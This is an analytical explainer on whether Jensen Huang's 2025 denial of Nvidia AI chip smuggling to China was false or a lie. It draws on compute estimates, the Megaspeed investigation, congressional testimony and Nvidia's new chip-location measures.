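In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", meaning the computing power available to Chinese companies for AI. Only part of this is smuggling. The rest is remote access, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China.

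Other figures allow a rough split between smuggling and renting. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power, not counting chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 24% of that total, and Zakaria's is about 16%. If Grunewald is right about the combined share, renting would account for between a fifth and a third of the total, and may well matter more than smuggling.

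Nobody has a good count of the chips China rents. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already add more than 60% to China's computing power, but said the true amount is unknown. Critics who cite the "almost half" figure against Huang's denial of diversion are therefore counting many chips his denial didn't cover.

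### Small for Nvidia, large for China

The dispute over scale is partly about which total to use. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case work out to about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost around $12 billion, or 3.4% of Nvidia's combined revenue of $346 billion in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Across Epoch AI's range, the share runs from about 1.5% to 8%. These percentages are somewhat high, because the price of a server includes parts that Nvidia doesn't make.

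Some critics give much higher numbers. Warren's letter cites Culper Research, which claimed that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short seller, a firm that profits when a company's share price falls. Its figure also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of whom may only be renting out chips legally.

The same 660,000 matters much more to China, because the export controls have kept its total computing power so low. King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States, and she thinks the controls are on the whole working. Smuggling that barely affects Nvidia's revenue could therefore have increased the computing power inside China by about half. An investor can reasonably treat that smuggling as minor, but it is a serious problem for the controls, which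 are meant to limit what Chinese developers can do.

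## Did Huang withdraw his denial, and was it true when he made it?

Huang has withdrawn the denial. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He did not accept that his earlier statements had been untrue. Whether they were untrue depends partly on what he knew in May 2025 about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the US government has since blacklisted.

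### Megaspeed

Huang told House members that Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed came to "a few billion dollars", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*. US investigators suspected that some of the hardware was reaching China. Megaspeed denies this.

Huang told the Senate that he first learned of the US investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later realised that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list. When Senator Mike Rounds asked about the decision, Huang said Nvidia had got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

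Huang gave his denial in Taipei on 17 May 2025, so he already knew that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a major customer, for diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed between two and six weeks later. It is unclear when Megaspeed obstructed the inspectors. If it was before 17 May, Nvidia already had a warning sign that it would soon treat as serious enough to end a relationship worth billions. If it was later, Huang may have known only that investigators had suspicions, and a cautious company might drop a customer over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

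Nvidia later gave much stronger assurances. As recently as October 2026, Huang claimed that Nvidia had looked into everything Megaspeed did with its chips and had "counted every one", according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026). Yet an earlier Nvidia audit had failed to find many of them. Epoch AI's list of cases implies that the missing hardware equaled roughly 120,000 H100s. At the price implied by the Super Micro case, that would be worth about $2 billion, a large part of Megaspeed's purchases.

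Nvidia may have later gained access and found the chips, as it says. But even a complete count only establishes where the chips were on the day of the inspection. The dealers in the DeepSeek story allegedly waited for inspectors to leave before dismantling the data centre. Senator Warren said that Huang must have "counted with his eyes closed", because the chips were now turning up in Shanghai. Her claim goes further than Bloomberg's reporting on the Shanghai rack, which found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent it.

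The lack of an official finding against Megaspeed before 2026 also doesn't clear the company, because the investigation reportedly ended early. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted the investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the links, and he says he did not believe she was a spy. The relationship is relevant to his denial because it may have given him information about Megaspeed that Nvidia's compliance staff lacked, or made him too ready to trust the company, though neither has been established.

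### The letters and the House interview

Members of Congress questioned Huang's denials well before the hearings. On 23 March 2026 Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked in a letter whether his remarks had misled the officials who grant export licences. An official deciding whether to license a sale to Southeast Asia has to judge how likely the chips are to end up in China, and might reasonably give weight to what the manufacturer says about diversion. Warren followed up with a letter to Nvidia on 1 June.

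House members questioned Huang under oath, in private, for about eleven hours on 1 December. That night the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a list of things it said he did not recall or know. According to the passage Slashdot quoted, the list included how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, and why it had stopped the sales. Huang repeatedly said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for these matters.

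The chairmen of the two House committees involved released the 253-page transcript on 4 December, so the public no longer has to rely on members' accounts. The chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in their summary, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of how evasive Huang was about smuggling, since lawmakers also asked him about his security clearance, his devices and his private life.

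In a more useful entry in the summary, which covers a passage of less than two pages, the chairmen say that Huang refused to repeat his earlier denials of smuggling and, after several follow-up questions, admitted that there was evidence of it. If they described the exchange fairly, he gave up the denial in private two days before he did so in public. A parallel release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), adds that he accepted the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips.

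Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs that committee, did not find Huang's vagueness about Megaspeed believable. Some of it is plausible, since a few billion dollars is around 1% of Nvidia's revenue over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the chief executive of such a large company could easily not know whether a customer had subsidiaries. It is harder to believe that he forgot why Nvidia had cut off a customer under federal investigation, especially one whose executive he knew personally.

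By Thursday Huang could give Rounds the reason. He may simply have asked his staff in the meantime, although the House committee pointed out that he had had 27 days to prepare. Teter had also testified on Wednesday, and AP's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges AI chip smuggling to China* said Teter's testimony contradicted Huang's.

### What Huang now concedes and denies

Huang made his admission in the Senate when the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang answered that the supply chain is complicated and that "along the path there are sources of leakages". The fullest version of his answer is in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026). The summary of his position below draws on that transcript and his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

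He concedes that:

- people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China;
- the chips leak out of the supply chain after Nvidia has sold them;
- no company can stop this alone, because smuggling is "too complex";
- recent reports raise further questions about Megaspeed and possible diversion.

He still denies that:

- Nvidia broke any export control law;
- it sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them to China, or would do so;
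- he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The concessions contradict most of what Huang said in Taipei. He said there that customers "monitor themselves very carefully", which is hard to reconcile with a supply chain full of leaks. He also said the machines were too big to smuggle, but he now says that people are smuggling computers. His new account fits the Singapore and American cases much better, since the alleged deception in those cases took place further down the supply chain.

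Huang worded his denials carefully. Nvidia often sells directly to server makers, so a promise about what it believed of its customers covers little of the route on which chips go missing. The promise also leaves out any customer that Nvidia suspected but kept supplying because it had not reached a firm belief. US export regulations set a lower standard than belief, defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which investigators may infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. That gives some legal weight to the House chairmen's accusation that Huang showed "willful blindness", though they were referring to his role in national security generally and did not identify an illegal sale.

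### Was the denial true in May 2025?

Huang said in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The most generous reading is that he meant only Grace Blackwell, the rack-scale system he went on to describe, though that doesn't fit the words "any AI chip". On this reading the statement was probably true when he made it, because the product was so new that nobody seems to have had public evidence in May 2025 that the racks were reaching China. It stopped being true within months. The loan documents that place Blackwell servers in Shanghai date from late 2025 onwards. Read this way, the statement also did not cover the H100s that smugglers were already trading. When Warren challenged him in the Senate, Huang defended his belief about Megaspeed rather than making this argument.

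Huang may instead have been honestly reporting that Nvidia had looked into the rumours and found nothing. He knew about the Megaspeed investigation, but that did not establish that chips had been smuggled, and Nvidia's own inspectors may not yet have encountered problems. However, Nvidia had reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell months earlier to audit their customers in Southeast Asia, which it probably would not have done without some sign of a problem. Huang also said that there was no evidence, not just that Nvidia had found none.

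There was already some evidence of smuggling when Huang denied it, and much of it was public. Singapore's prosecutors had brought the server fraud case, and The Information had reported on several large smuggling networks. Warren told the hearing that the New York Times had run a front-page story on smuggling before Huang's denial.

None of this proved that a particular chip had reached China, and Huang could fairly have said that the evidence was thin or untested in court. But a criminal charge that buyers lied about who would use their servers is evidence of diversion, even if the defendants are acquitted.

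Later cases suggest that the denial was also wrong about what was happening at the time. American prosecutors allege that Super Micro servers were going to China in April and May 2025, when Nvidia was mocking "tall tales" of smuggling and Huang was speaking in Taipei. Huang could not have read about that case at the time, so it does not show that he was dishonest.

Huang's statement was therefore false as he said it. A narrower claim, that Nvidia's own checks had found no diversion, might have been true, depending on when Megaspeed kept the inspectors away from those boxes.

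### Did he lie?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it. In her opening statement, Warren expressed no doubt that Huang had lied about smuggling, about counting Megaspeed's chips and about the Chinese military's access to them, as part of a "deliberate strategy" to make billions from front companies. She overstated one detail when she accused him of "swearing" that there was no evidence, because he was talking to a reporter in Taipei, not under oath.

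Huang rejected the charge. "It was not a lie," he told Warren, according to Mollman. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He also said, "I made statements that were truthful," a line Bell (2026) put at the top of *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Warren responded by asking whether he was testifying that he knew no chip had been diverted, as a clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026) shows.

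A belief about one customer can't support a denial about every AI chip, but it offers some support for Huang's honesty. If he believed that Megaspeed was innocent, he would not have seen the investigation he had known about since 2024 as evidence of smuggling. But he would still have had to overlook Singapore, which was investigating Nvidia shipments when he spoke. He may have dismissed that case as unproven, or he may have known that "no evidence" was too strong. Nothing made public so far shows which is true.

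Nvidia's internal records might show whether Huang's denial was true when he made it. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents and correspondence. The House chairmen say Huang told them he routinely deletes his messages, so those may be of little help.

The Justice Department has taken Huang's side on the separate question of whether he committed a crime. ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reports a 6 December interview in which Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department "absolutely" had no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed one. President Trump had gone further in November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned. Trump said the department had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was "exonerated".

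Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), however, cites sources who said the department never formally investigated Huang. Blanche relied on its continuing investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was not a target and had supplied documents and interviews. Those investigations had found no evidence that Huang knowingly transferred sensitive technology to China, but that could change as they continued.

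Investigators looking closely at two suspected smuggling routes had found nothing to implicate Huang, which supports his claim that Nvidia did not knowingly supply smugglers. Their finding has little bearing on whether he told the truth in Taipei, because an executive can make a false statement to a journalist without violating export law. Warren suggested that he might have broken securities law by misleading investors, but Reuters' account does not suggest that the department examined that.

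### Fleet Intelligence

Huang's written testimony to the Senate described measures to address smuggling as well as defending Nvidia. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang said would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Mollman describes it as a way to help identify where Nvidia's chips are.

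If Fleet Intelligence works, it would let Nvidia locate chips after selling them, which the company once presented as something it could not do. A location check would be particularly useful against the schemes in the Singapore and American cases because it would test where a server is without relying on the buyer's paperwork, but it would have to keep running after delivery.

The tool would also be less useful if customers could refuse it. An honest data-centre operator has little reason to refuse, but a front company would do so if it could, or disconnect the machines before moving them. Voluntary checks would still help a little, because Nvidia could inspect the customers who refused. Nvidia has opposed making location checks mandatory, and Warren told the hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully in 2025 to remove new chip export restrictions from the annual defence bill. Scott asked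 Huang to be "full throated" in supporting the export control bills that senators want to attach to the next defence bill.
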